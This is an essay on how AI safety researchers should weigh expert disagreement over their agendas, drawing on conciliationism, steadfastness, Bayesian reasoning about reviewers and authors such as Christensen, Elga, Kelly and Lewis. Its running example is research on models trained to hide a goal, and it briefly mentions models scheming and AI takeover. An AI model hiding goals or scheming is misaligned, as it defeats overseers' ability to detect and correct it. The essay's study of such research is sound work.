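# When AI safety researchers should change direction because experts disagree, and when they should persist

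## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is research meant to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from causing serious harm. Most people in the field work on a *research agenda*, a connected set of problems and methods that a group pursues because it expects them to help. The field is young and has few results that would settle its arguments, and capable researchers often think one another's agendas are misguided. Researchers have not agreed on how far such disagreement should change what they believe, or on the separate question of whether it should also change what they work on.

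Suppose a researcher has spent three years training small language models to hide a goal and developing methods to uncover it. She hopes the methods will one day work on systems far more capable than any person. The methods improve every year, but several colleagues whose judgement she trusts on most things have read her papers and tell her the work will not help. No experiment she could run this year would show who is right.

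### What "it will not help" can mean

Her colleagues could have any of three complaints. They may think advanced AI is not dangerous enough to need this research. They may accept the danger but think her agenda would not reduce it even if it succeeded. Or they may think the agenda would help if somebody carried it through, but that her group is not making progress. These are the disputes over danger, relevance and progress.

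The dispute over AI's dangers is largely about future facts. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks public debates about AI risk into chains of premises. In one debate, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, holds that developers can keep AI safe by improving its guardrails as the technology gradually advances. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, replies that permanent safety would require software that never has bugs. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and mostly accept the same current facts, but they disagree about where the technology is heading and whether anyone can control it. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, argue that since almost nobody wants an AI takeover, researchers who put other aims first must find a takeover implausible. This does not quite follow, because a researcher can think a takeover possible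 and still judge that the harms of today's systems deserve attention first. Some of the people most worried about AI concede that they could be wrong about the whole subject. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the AI company Anthropic says its picture of rapid AI progress "may be completely wrongheaded". If so, the case for every agenda in the field weakens, which gives a researcher no reason to switch from one to another.

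The dispute over relevance is between people who agree about the danger. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit research group, reviewed the field's current proposals and explained why he thought most of them neglected the hard part of the problem. He expected that a system would at some point become generally capable rather suddenly, and that the good behaviour researchers had built into it would not carry over. An agenda can achieve everything its founders promised and still be open to this objection. *Disagreements about Alignment*, an essay on the field's methods, asks whether an agenda, if it succeeds, will have contributed meaningfully to *alignment*, that is, to making a very capable system do what people actually want. Two researchers can agree that it will and still disagree about whether it is the most promising agenda or the most likely to succeed.

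Progress is sometimes easy to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports on AI systems that worked as researchers on ten known kinds of misbehaviour. It used 28 experienced human researchers for comparison and measured results with public benchmarks and automated auditing tools. Such measurements can show whether a method beats its predecessor. But the paper acknowledges that its scores are only proxies for how a model would misbehave in real use, and whether they are good proxies is itself a question of relevance. So if the colleagues doubt the relevance of the researcher's agenda and she responds with a chart of rising detection rates, she is defending the agenda's progress, which they did not question.

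### Why relevance is hard to settle

Researchers agree on many broad priorities, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records. They find it much harder to agree on whether a particular agenda would do any good.

One reason is that the systems of greatest concern do not exist yet. In most sciences, when two frameworks predict different outcomes for an experiment, somebody runs the experiment. *Disagreements about Alignment* points out that in AI safety the frameworks differ over systems that nobody can test. Researchers also disagree about how much present systems can tell them. Their views range from believing that a method that works on today's models will work on their successors to believing that success today carries no information about them. Most people fall somewhere in between, and two of them can look at the same result and disagree about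 whether the problem is nearly solved or nobody has touched it. Better models do not remove the difficulty, since safety researchers must still judge each new system before its release, largely on evidence from older ones.

Success is also hard to observe. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) contrasts alignment with research that aims to make AI more capable, where engineers train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. In alignment, the outcome of interest is whether a powerful deployed model takes a harmful action, and nobody can safely release a dangerous system to find out. Researchers therefore rely on tests of honesty, probes of a model's internal workings, and experiments on models deliberately given a flaw, like those of the researcher above. Someone then has to judge what these substitutes imply about how the deployed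 model would behave. Bowkis et al. class that judgement, along with the choice of which research directions to pursue, among tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. This problem affects the researcher's assessment of her own agenda as much as her colleagues' assessment of it.

Other sciences have made large errors of judgement too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium that was supposed to carry light, until experiment and then relativity theory led them to abandon it. Physicists could be wrong for decades without serious harm, but a mistaken assurance that an AI system is safe could lead to its release before anybody notices the mistake. The problem is worse in some kinds of research than in others. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, thinks that experiments and formal methods make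 some alignment research much easier to evaluate than conceptual work. Even for experimental work, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) identifies two underlying disagreements, one about how much such work has taught anyone that will hold for superhuman systems, and the other about how far research that looks good on measurable goals advances the goals that nobody can measure.

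Researchers also disagree about how AI will develop. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes expects future AI to be a different type from today's language models, and to be ruthless by default. To him, colleagues who study language models and put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or less look "bizarrely over-optimistic". If he is right, an agenda that depends on the peculiarities of language models loses much of its point, however well researchers carry it out.

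A research agenda can depend on many assumptions. *Inoculation prompting* is a technique in which developers ask a model for mild misbehaviour during training to keep it from progressing to worse. In its entry *Inoculation prompting* (2025), the annual catalogue Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists about a dozen assumptions behind the hope that the technique will help. These include that language models might scale up to human-level generality, that development will be fairly smooth, and that models will find it hard to deceive people without practice. A critic needs to reject only one or two of these assumptions to doubt that the technique will help.

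People also fear different harms. Jha and colleagues give the example of work to stop language models from stating falsehoods. Someone worried about misinformation will welcome it, but someone worried about takeover may object because it makes models more competent and perhaps better at scheming. Such disagreements don't come from simple errors, and Dellsén and Baghramian observe in *Disagreement in Science* that the same is true of most disputes between scientists, which come from differences in method and background assumptions.

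### Credence, peers and evidence about oneself

A *credence* is a degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability between 0 and 1. Someone might have a credence of 0.8 that tomorrow will be sunny, then lower it to 0.4 after reading an updated forecast. Two people can disagree even when both think a claim is more likely true than false, as when one has a credence of 0.9 and the other 0.6.

Credences also show why the disputes over danger, relevance and progress are so easy to confuse. The researcher's credence that her work will help is, roughly, a product:

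P(AI is dangerous enough) × P(the agenda's success would reduce the danger, given that) × P(her group succeeds, given both)

Suppose, for illustration, that she puts these at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The product is 0.06, which may be enough to justify a career if the stakes are large. Now suppose that three colleagues each divide a different one of these numbers by ten. All three get 0.006 and tell her that the work will not help, each for a different reason.

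An *epistemic peer* is someone about as well informed and competent on the disputed question as oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) describes two students, Janice and Danny, who often get different answers to their mathematics homework. When they differ, Janice turns out to be right 40% of the time, Danny 40%, and neither of them the other 20%. The next time they differ, if there is no sign that either has an advantage, Danny has no more reason to bet on his own answer than on hers. Peers need not match in every respect, since more time spent on a question can make up for, say, a stronger bias. Two people can also be peers on one question but not on another. After three years the researcher surely knows better than her colleagues whether her methods are improving, but that advantage may not extend to whether the methods matter, because the same three years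 may have given her a stake in the answer. Often one cannot tell who is better placed, as when a neighbour disagrees about next year's property taxes.

*Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is, as opposed to evidence about the subject itself. In the standard case, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, a pilot named Aisha works out from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is high enough to risk hypoxia, a lack of oxygen that impairs reasoning while the person still feels lucid, and she knows that pilots at that altitude get such calculations right only half the time. Her altitude is not evidence about how much fuel she has, but it gives her good reason to doubt her calculation. By contrast, Christensen's (2010) *Higher-Order Evidence* explains that a new weather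 forecast gives a reason to revise an old credence without suggesting that anybody reasoned badly.

Many philosophers count disagreement as higher-order evidence. An experiment in which the researcher's methods miss a hidden goal is evidence about the methods. If several able colleagues have read exactly what she has read and remain unconvinced, their disagreement suggests that she may have misjudged what she read. Philosophers dispute whether such higher-order evidence should change her belief about the agenda itself, just as they dispute whether Aisha should become less sure about the fuel.

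### Believing in an agenda and working on it

*Pursuit* means working on an idea, which does not require believing that the idea is true or likely to succeed. A man who has lost his keys may think they are probably at the office and still check his coat first because it is closer.

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a scientific theory and pursuing it. Fleisher (2022), in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*, illustrates the distinction with stomach ulcers. In 1980 doctors agreed that excess acid caused ulcers, treatments based on that theory worked reasonably well, and a landmark study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren had some promising results for a bacterial cause, but the evidence as a whole favoured the acid theory. They pursued the bacterial theory anyway, and eventually won a Nobel Prize for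 it. Their success may be unrepresentative, since few people write about unlikely theories that failed, but Fleisher's argument does not depend on it. A testable theory, for instance, is worth some work even if it is probably false, because researchers will learn something from the test whatever the result.

Someone who cannot decide whether a claim is true can suspend judgement, but she may still have to act. A doctor who thinks surgery and medication equally good for her patient still has to treat the patient, and while she hesitates she is in effect choosing not to operate. Similarly, a researcher with no settled view of her agenda still has to choose whether to work on it or on something else.

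### One person's choice and the field's

What a researcher should work on is also a different question from how the field should spread its people and money. In *The Rationality of Scientific Reasoning in the Context of Pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer propose that a line of work is worth pursuing, for a particular scientist or community, exactly when it serves the goals of that scientist or community. A scientist can therefore think that somebody should pursue a rival theory without concluding that she should do so herself, and a community whose members all agree about which theories are promising can still divide the work.

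A sensible division of research need not consist of the best individual projects. In an example from Šešelja and colleagues, two theories look most promising when judged separately, but one of them would use up the entire budget. It may then be better to fund the other together with a third, somewhat weaker theory. Organisations face this kind of choice, but single researchers rarely do. *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum post that introduced the company's statement, describes a range of research meant to cover scenarios from safety being easy to it being extremely difficult.

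Safety research is spread unevenly across topics. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025 and found 72% of them in three areas: interpretability, which studies the computations inside a model (34.9%); red-teaming, which attacks models to find their failures (19.3%); and training methods for alignment (18.2%). The count covers only peer-reviewed papers, so it misses a good deal of what the field publishes on forums and company websites. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) sorts research agendas by the problem they address. It lists 24 agendas for the problem of specifying human values and 6 for the problem of building systems that accept correction. These figures are also rough, since *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that each entry in the catalogue took about two hours of work.

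An uneven spread of researchers across problems does not prove a misallocation, because some problems may offer less to do. But it does affect what a colleague's advice means. "Too many people are doing this" can be good advice to a funder and poor advice to a researcher who is better at this work than at anything else.

There are three competing positions on what she should do. The first is that she should defer, which means moving her credence towards the sceptics' and changing her work to match. The second is that she should rely on her own assessment of the arguments and persist for as long as it favours the agenda. The third is that she should lower her confidence and carry on, because an agenda can be worth pursuing at a credence well below the one she started with.

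## The case for letting sceptical experts change your mind

The first position rests on *conciliationism*, the view that someone who learns that an epistemic peer disagrees should move her credence towards the peer's. In its best-known argument, from *Epistemology of Disagreement*, Christensen (2007) imagines being one of five people who agree to add a 20% tip to a restaurant bill and split the total evenly. He calculates in his head that each owes $43, and a friend gets $45. The two have done this many times and usually agree, and when they have disagreed, each has been right equally often. Neither is tired or has drunk more than the other, and both feel about as sure as usual. Christensen concludes that he should now think $43 and $45 roughly equally likely.

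Christensen grants that his own sum still looks right to him and that this is some evidence that his friend slipped, but her answer is just as much evidence that he did. If his watch reads 4:10 and hers, an equally good one, reads 4:20, he has no reason to trust his own just because it is on his wrist. He also points out that before either of them did the sum, he would have said that if they came to differ, each was equally likely to be wrong. He knew even then that he would find his own reasoning convincing, so when he does, that should not change his mind about who is more reliable.

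Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, states the underlying rule, which he calls Independence. When someone disputes a claim of mine, I have to judge how much her opinion is worth without relying on the reasoning that led me to the claim. This rules out the argument "it's $43, so she must have made the mistake", which would let a beginner dismiss any number of experts. Philosophers who reject the rule would sometimes let the disagreement itself count against the peer. The rule still leaves plenty of other grounds for discounting people. The researcher from the previous section may discount a reviewer because he only skimmed her papers, but not because he fails to see that her methods will matter for more capable systems, since that is the point in dispute.

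Christensen can ignore his friend if she says that each person owes $450, more than the whole bill. This seems to conflict with the rule, but he explains that he isn't ignoring her simply because $450 is wrong. He has checked her answer by a kind of reasoning much more reliable than mental arithmetic, and has no sign that she did the same. The researcher can likewise dismiss a reviewer's claim that the methods missed a hidden goal if the published logs show that they found it. Disputes about whether an agenda is relevant seldom allow such a quick check.

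In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues for the *equal weight view* of how far one should move when an adviser disagrees. Before thinking a question through, a person can estimate how likely she would be to be right if she and the adviser disagreed about it. If they then do disagree, she should have that much confidence in her own answer, adjusted for anything she has learned about the circumstances, such as that the adviser can't think straight in hot weather and the day was hot. The figure is 50% for a peer and lower for a better judge, so the view covers experts as well as equals.

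Elga's main argument is about two friends who watch a long series of horse races and never learn the official results. They often disagree about which horse won. Suppose one of them were entitled to be 70% confident of her own verdict each time they disagreed. After enough races, she could conclude that she was the better judge just by comparing her friend's verdicts with her own. Elga thinks this is absurd, even if she really is the better judge. An AI safety researcher reasons in the same way if she has disagreed with the same critics about ten agendas, none of which anyone has been able to test, and concludes that the critics have poor judgement about agendas.

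### What a rejection is worth

Bayes' rule turns this into numbers, provided one can estimate how reviewers behave. Suppose the researcher has a credence of 0.30 that her agenda will help. Suppose also that reviewers reject 40% of the agendas that would help and 80% of those that wouldn't. These rates are invented, and how accurate reviewers are in fact is a separate question. Out of 100 agendas like hers, 30 would help, and a reviewer rejects 12 of them. He also rejects 56 of the other 70. So 12 of the 68 rejected agendas would have helped:

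P(helps | rejected) = (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.12 / 0.68 ≈ 0.18

The same calculation is easier to extend using odds. She starts with odds of 3 to 7 that the agenda is good. A rejection is half as likely for a good agenda as for a bad one, so each independent rejection halves the odds. After one, two and three rejections, the odds are 3 to 14, 3 to 28 and 3 to 56, which are credences of about 0.18, 0.10 and 0.05.

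These reviewers reject 40% of good agendas, but their rejections still carry information because they reject 80% of bad ones. If they rejected 80% of good agendas too, the researcher could ignore them. A favourable review would triple the odds that her agenda is good, raising the probability from 0.30 to 0.56. Because the reviewers are so severe, she learns more from their praise than from their rejection.

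The example also shows what giving equal weight means. Suppose that one proposed agenda in eight would help, and that the researcher judges agendas exactly as well as the reviewers do. Her own approval of the agenda then raises her credence from 0.125 to 0.30, the credence she had above. A reviewer who starts from 0.125 and rejects the agenda ends at about 0.07. When they compare verdicts, both should move to 0.18, because each now has one approval and one rejection as evidence. Her own verdict is then one piece of evidence among several. If three years of work would have led her to approve the agenda whether or not it was any good, her approval is not evidence for it, and she should go back to 0.125 before counting anyone else's verdict.

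In this case the two end up close to the midpoint, but equal weight doesn't always mean splitting the difference. In Christensen's example, someone is 0.92 confident of a claim, having held back a little because he knows he makes mistakes, and then learns that a peer is 0.91 confident. Splitting the difference would slightly lower his confidence, but he should raise it, because her agreement makes it less likely that he made a mistake.

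### Three reviewers with one source

Her credence should fall to 0.05 only if the three rejections are independent, meaning that for agendas of the same quality, one reviewer's rejection doesn't make another's more likely. If the second and third reviewers simply read the first one's report and repeat it, they would reject the agenda whenever he did, whether it was good or bad. Their rejections then add no evidence, and her credence should stay at about 0.18. If each of them instead copies the first reviewer half the time and otherwise judges for himself, then after a first rejection each rejects 70% of good agendas and 90% of bad ones, and three rejections should lower her credence to about 0.11.

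Reviewers' opinions may not be independent even if no one copied anyone else. The reviewers may have had the same teacher or read the same forum. They may all assume that dangerous AI will work nothing like today's language models, and so reject every agenda that studies language models. In that case, three objections amount to one argument, and its strength depends on how good the assumption is. The researcher will learn more by asking each reviewer why he objects and how he reached that view than by counting objections.

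*The puzzle of scientific disagreement* (Cocchiaro and Trpin, 2025) describes a public dispute in the spring of 2020 between the epidemiologists Neil Ferguson and Johan Giesecke over how deadly COVID-19 was and how much lockdowns would help. Ferguson said in an interview that most epidemiologists agreed with him. Much of the relevant work was still in preprints, so he was probably speaking of the colleagues he knew, and Cocchiaro and Trpin suggest that those colleagues may have shared his background. Similarly, when everyone in an AI safety researcher's own group thinks the agenda is promising, they may be repeating the judgement that brought them into the group.

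When opinions really are independent, though, the disagreement of many peers can outweigh even careful thought. Elga considers someone who disagrees with 99 people she regards as peers, and says her own assessment should count for no more than a hundredth of the total. If 99 people who are as good at arithmetic as she is separately get the same answer to a sum and she gets another, she should be very confident that theirs is right. Some philosophers who resist conciliationism for a single disagreement with a single peer accept much of this. Tebben (2013), in *Peer Disagreement and the Limits of Coherent Error Attribution*, thinks one may usually hold firm in that case by supposing that the peer had a lapse. This explanation becomes less believable with each further disagreement, just as bad luck is a less believable explanation for a batter's twenty straight misses than for one. Tebben applies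 this to leading researchers in mature fields, who would abandon promising work too easily if they gave way to every dissenting peer, but would have too much licence to pursue unpromising work if they never gave way.

### Lewis on epistemic modesty

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) is the fullest defence of deference from the community around AI safety. Lewis, who then worked on catastrophic biological risks, wrote it for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping groups with close ties to AI safety. He argues that on almost any question, people should give their own conviction no more weight than any one peer's, and less than an expert's.

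In his main example, Adam and Beatrice are peers who have argued at length about whether a tree is an oak. Adam's credence is 0.8 and Beatrice's is 0.4. Oliver has never seen the tree and knows only their credences and that they are equally good judges, so his best estimate is 0.6. Over ten thousand such disagreements, Oliver would do better by splitting the difference than by always leaning towards Adam. Adam knows everything Oliver knows, so he should do the same. Adam has also seen the shape of the leaves, but his 0.8 already reflects that, and adjusting the average because of the leaves would count them twice. Averaging helps more when there are more judges. If their errors are independent, the average of ten guesses is typically about three times closer to the truth than a single guess, and the average of a hundred is about ten times closer.

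Lewis expects people to look for exceptions, and he asks anyone who dismisses the experts as biased, "How are you better?" Showing that the experts have a fault isn't enough if the critic shares it, or if the experts are still better informed. He recommends that someone who thinks she has evidence the experts lack show it to them. If they change their minds, the evidence was as strong as she thought, but if they barely move, she should think less of it. The researcher has already run this test, since her colleagues have read her papers and remain unconvinced.

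Lewis describes a practical hazard of this kind of deference. Suppose Beatrice moves to 0.6 and reports it, while Adam still reports 0.8. Charlie, whose own view is 0.4, averages the three numbers and gets 0.6. Their original opinions average only 0.53, and Charlie has in effect counted Adam's one and a half times. Lewis's remedy is to keep two credences, one "by my lights" and one "all things considered". People should usually publish the first, so that others can combine independent opinions, and rely on the second themselves.

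Lewis's argument draws on a theorem from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). Aumann considers two people who start with the same probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule on different information. He proves that if their resulting credences in a claim are *common knowledge*, meaning that both know them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end, then the credences must be equal. It isn't enough for each to know the other's credence. Suppose both start by thinking every possible bias of a coin equally likely, and each sees one private toss, one heads and the other tails. Their credences that the next toss will be heads are 2/3 and 1/3, and once they exchange these numbers, both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many tosses the other saw, a single exchange may not be enough, because 2/3 could come from one head in one toss or three heads in four. They have to keep exchanging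 revised credences until these match.

The theorem doesn't show that safety researchers who keep disagreeing are irrational, because they may have started with different probabilities about how AI will develop. Aumann remarks that people who respect one another do "disagree heartily" about probabilities. He thinks this might be evidence against the assumption of shared starting points, or might only mean that each suspects the other of systematic bias. The coin example still applies, because a colleague who reports a credence of 0.1 that an agenda will help may have thought about it for an afternoon or for years, and the researcher needs to know which before she decides how much to change her own credence.

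Lewis's procedure is hardest to follow when it is unclear who the experts are. In the early 1940s, he notes, experts on explosives would probably have denied that anyone could soon build a bomb many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said the opposite. Knowing which group to ask required some understanding of the physics. When experts in a field are divided, he recommends having little confidence in any answer. In AI safety, that would lower the researcher's confidence both in her agenda and in whatever her critics would have her do instead. But he does not think she must stop. If everyone deferred, nobody would discover when the experts were wrong, so he is happy for people to build a case against the consensus while believing that they themselves are probably mistaken. Under the first position, by contrast, she should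 change her work as well as her level of confidence.

### Nobody is an exact peer

Real scientists are never perfectly matched like the diners in the restaurant, because one has read more and another is better at experiments. If conciliationism applied only to exact peers, it would not apply to anyone in AI safety.

Cocchiaro and Trpin count two scientists as peers if they have similar rates of success and failure in the area, even if they differ in other respects. For example, primatologists at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology and at Kyoto's Primate Research Institute set up and interpret their experiments very differently, but can still be peers on how great apes use gestures. Cocchiaro and Trpin add that denying peerhood doesn't help much, because if two people aren't equals, one of them is presumably better placed, and the other has even more reason to give way.

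Christensen makes a similar point with two doctors who disagree about a diagnosis. The first is 65% confident in his own diagnosis and 35% in his colleague's, and she is confident in the reverse proportions. If he knows that she is slightly more reliable than he is, he should treat the patient according to her diagnosis, even though he feels persuaded only by his own reasoning. It would be strange if a small drop in her reliability then entitled him to ignore her. Differences in ability affect how far one should move towards another person's view, but they rarely justify not moving at all. The reviewers in the Bayesian example needn't be the researcher's peers either, because she needs to know only how often they reject good and bad agendas.

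The main difficulty is estimating those rates. Diners can check their sums with a calculator, and forecasters find out the next day whether it rained. But almost nobody has a record of correctly judging which safety agendas will matter for systems that don't yet exist. The researcher therefore has to guess how good her reviewers are, and her other opinions about AI will influence that guess.

Elga considers this problem in a political case, where Ann and Beth disagree about abortion and also about whether people have souls and whether rights are central to ethics. Even when Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most of the related questions, so she doesn't regard Beth as a peer on this one. If Ann tries to set aside all of these questions together, too little of her outlook remains for her to have any definite opinion of Beth's judgement. The equal weight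 view therefore doesn't require Ann to suspend judgement about abortion. By the same reasoning, a researcher who expects powerful AI to grow out of language models could largely discount a critic who expects something quite different. This makes conciliationism less demanding, but it also gives researchers much less reason to change their minds in the field's deepest disputes. They still have strong reason to reconsider when a reviewer shares nearly all of their assumptions and rejects the agenda anyway, so they should take those critics most seriously.

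### Conciliationism applied to itself

The philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position that able philosophers reject. Someone who accepts it must therefore become less sure of it, which gives her less reason to give way to her peers about anything, including that view. Lewis admits that few of the people he would normally defer to accept a view as strong as his.

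Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, concedes that a conciliatory view without exceptions gives incoherent advice when people disagree about how to respond to disagreement, and he abandons it. He keeps a version that recommends moving towards the other person's view on many subjects, but not on disagreement itself. Lewis makes the same exception and calls it inelegant, though he notes that other theories have similar problems when applied to themselves. Christensen told the philosophy magazine 3:16 AM that he is much less confident of conciliationism than he would be if all excellent epistemologists endorsed it, and joked that he is probably still a little more confident than it allows.

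Exempting a theory from its own rule does look like special pleading, but the objection is a much bigger problem for conciliationism as a general theory than for the advice to the researcher. Christensen reports that even opponents of the theory typically agree about the restaurant bill, so the dispute is over how far that verdict extends. Nor does doubt about the theory justify returning to her original confidence. Suppose she thinks it 60% likely that she should move to 0.18 after a rejection and 40% likely that she may stay at 0.30. If she weights the two figures by those probabilities, she ends up at about 0.23.

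## The case for relying on your own assessment

*Steadfastness* is the view that a person may keep the same level of confidence in a claim when a peer disagrees, even if she is no cleverer than her critics. When two equally able people study the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, usually at least one of them has misread it, and some defenders of steadfastness think that what each should believe depends on who misread it.

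### Reading the evidence correctly

Kelly (2006) argues in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* that two people who are equally clever and equally well informed can still differ in how well they weigh the evidence on a particular occasion. Similarly, one of two equally skilled chess players may lose a game badly without being the weaker player. So a researcher who has weighed the evidence correctly may keep her belief and still regard the critic who got it wrong as a peer. If she misread the evidence, her belief was already unreasonable before the critic disagreed. Philosophers often call this the *right reasons* view.

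Kelly supports relying on your own assessment with a thought experiment about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice that has long divided philosophers. If a tyrant killed everyone who defended one of the two answers, the survivors would all agree, but the arguments for the banned answer would be as good as before. Kelly then imagines a world with the same arguments as ours, where everyone who has studied the problem happens to prefer one answer. He doubts that a student there should reach a different conclusion from a student here. The tyrant example is convincing, and it applies to AI safety, where an objection doesn't get weaker when the people who made it leave the field. The second example is less convincing, because if hundreds of able people had each examined both sides and chosen the same one, the student would have some reason to suspect a flaw in the arguments for the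 other.

Kelly later gave up the strict version. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2011), he describes a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture and correctly recognises that the proof is sound. She shows it to her colleagues one after another, and each independently judges it unsound. Kelly thinks she can't reasonably remain almost certain that the proof is sound. He adds that the first colleague's verdict must already count for something, because if she could ignore it, she could ignore the second in the same way, and so on through the whole profession.

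Kelly's revised position, the *total evidence view*, is that both the original evidence and the opinions of peers count. Suppose one person has a credence of 0.8 in a hypothesis, a peer has 0.2, and their shared evidence supports 0.2. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5. Kelly agrees that the second person should become a little more confident in the hypothesis, but he finds it implausible that she should move as far as the person who made the mistake. In another example, the evidence supports 0.3, but two peers misjudge it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. Splitting the difference would put both at 0.8, but Kelly doubts that this alone would make their badly supported belief reasonable.

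He allows that the opinions of enough independent peers could outweigh almost any evidence. Where people mostly believe what their teachers believed, he would heavily discount the number of people on each side, so the arguments themselves would matter more.

Another philosopher, Stewart Cohen, denies that the equal weight view ignores the original evidence. In *A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View*, he argues that it is a version of the total evidence view. He defends this fully for the person Kelly wants to protect, the one who read the evidence correctly, but only tentatively for the one who misread it.

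Kelly's view is hard to apply. A researcher who has misjudged her agenda will feel just as sure as one who has judged it well, and Kelly admits that a researcher may not be able to tell which case she is in. His view still gives her more reason to go back to the experiments and the objections than to count her critics.

### Working from a disputed claim

In *Persistent disagreement*, Elgin thinks that Kelly's earlier view makes each side regard the other as irrational without being able to point to a flaw. Her example is two paleontologists with the same evidence. Jack thinks the Neanderthals died out, and Jill thinks they evolved into later hominids whose descendants are alive today. If Jack can dismiss Jill's opinion merely because it differs from his, the disagreement gives him no reason to re-examine his own. But if he suspended judgement on every claim that some peer rejects, he would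 have very little left to reason from, because paleontologists also dispute how the Neanderthals made tools, organised their communities and resisted disease.

Elgin's solution is to ask what people should *accept* rather than what they should believe. Belief isn't voluntary, because evidence either convinces someone or it doesn't. Accepting a claim means adopting a policy of using it as a premise in reasoning or as a basis for action, in order to find things out. Someone with an irrational fear of frogs can accept that frogs are harmless and let her toddler wade in a frog pond. Whether to keep accepting a disputed claim is then a practical question that depends on what one would lose by giving it up. Jack can keep working from his view of the Neanderthals while thinking that Jill is mistaken but perfectly rational, as jurors who disagree about a difficult case often think of one another.

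The researcher who trains small models to hide goals needs premises of this kind. She assumes that such a model resembles a far more capable one that hides a goal without being trained to. If she dropped that assumption whenever a colleague rejected it, she would have no way to choose her next experiment. Elgin's argument justifies using the assumption as a premise, but not telling a funder that it is probably true.

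Elgin's defence applies only when the evidence is really equivocal and the people who disagree know enough for their opinions to be worth accepting. Two people who know almost no economics and argue over whether Liberia's dependence on US currency weakens the dollar should both stop. Safety researchers are plainly competent to judge experiments on today's models. It is less clear whether anyone can yet judge which of those experiments will matter for much more capable systems. If nobody can, Elgin's defence doesn't cover that dispute.

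Lougheed makes a related argument in the doctoral thesis *Disagreement and Change of View*, defending researchers who hold firm when doing so will benefit inquiry. The main objection is that this is a practical reason for persisting, which has no bearing on whether the belief is justified. Lougheed replies that the reason is epistemic but concerns what people will come to know later. That may be so, but the researcher can't use such a reason to judge how likely her agenda is to help, given what she knows today.

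### Disagreement about what counts as evidence

Experts sometimes disagree even though neither side has misread anything. Borge and Lo Guercio (2021), in *Learning from Scientific Disagreement*, discuss a dispute about randomised controlled trials in medicine. These trials use chance to decide which patients get a treatment, so that doctors can't steer the healthier ones towards it. Proponents of evidence-based medicine rank them above reasoning about biological mechanisms. Critics reply that a correlation may be spurious unless somebody can explain how the treatment produces the effect. So if nobody understands how a drug works, one doctor might read an excellent trial and conclude that the drug is effective, while another reads the same trial and suspends judgement, and a larger trial wouldn't settle their disagreement.

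Borge and Lo Guercio call a person's policy for forming beliefs her *epistemic perspective*. It includes her goals and how she weighs different kinds of evidence. A perspective is fundamental if she has no deeper one by which to judge it. They adapt an argument by the philosopher David Lewis to show that a reasonable fundamental perspective must rank at least as high as its rivals by its own standards. If following it meant adopting a rival with the opposite advice, nobody could follow it consistently. Each doctor can therefore assess the other's perspective only by using her own, which gives her no reason to switch. Christensen's Independence rule would require her to set her own reasoning aside, but here that would leave her nothing to judge with. Borge and Lo Guercio conclude that both doctors may keep their views.

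They apply this only to fundamental disputes between people who are otherwise peers. They expect scientists to adjust their views somewhat when they share a perspective and one of them has made a mistake, or when new data would settle the question. They also answer the charge that they beg the question by assuming that conciliationism isn't part of everyone's fundamental perspective. They reply that conciliationists don't have to include it, and Elga's work on disagreement about disagreement suggests that conciliationists can't do so coherently.

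The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a person may rely on a perspective because it rates highly by its own standards. Borge and Lo Guercio concede in a footnote that such a rating may not count for much. An astrologer's method could also rate highly by its own standards, and Borge and Lo Guercio treat this as a necessary but not sufficient condition for a reasonable perspective.

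AI safety has disputes much like the doctors'. Suppose a technique finds the hidden goal in 95 of 100 test models and nobody knows why it works. One researcher may count this as good evidence that it will work on future systems, while her critic wants an explanation first. If that is why he rejects her agenda, his rejection is poor evidence that she made a reasoning mistake. But these two may agree on more than the doctors do. They could check how often unexplained techniques have kept working on the next generation of models, and both might accept the result as relevant.

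### Yudkowsky on when experts fail

The philosophers' examples mostly involve people of similar standing. In *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, asks when an outsider may disagree with a whole profession. He argues against "modest epistemology", roughly the doctrine that people should hardly ever trust their own judgement over that of the majority or recognised experts.

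Yudkowsky's argument starts from financial markets. An amateur can't expect to spot an underpriced share, because professionals who notice one buy it, which raises the price. Most institutions have no comparable way of correcting mistakes. Yudkowsky had concluded, along with some economists he followed, that the Bank of Japan was creating too little money and that this was greatly harming the country. The bank's governors did not stand to gain personally from a better policy, and an outsider who saw the mistake could not correct it by trading. When the bank later created more money, he took the growth that followed as confirmation. Growth has many causes, so this is only modest support for his view of the policy, but his argument about incentives doesn't depend on it.

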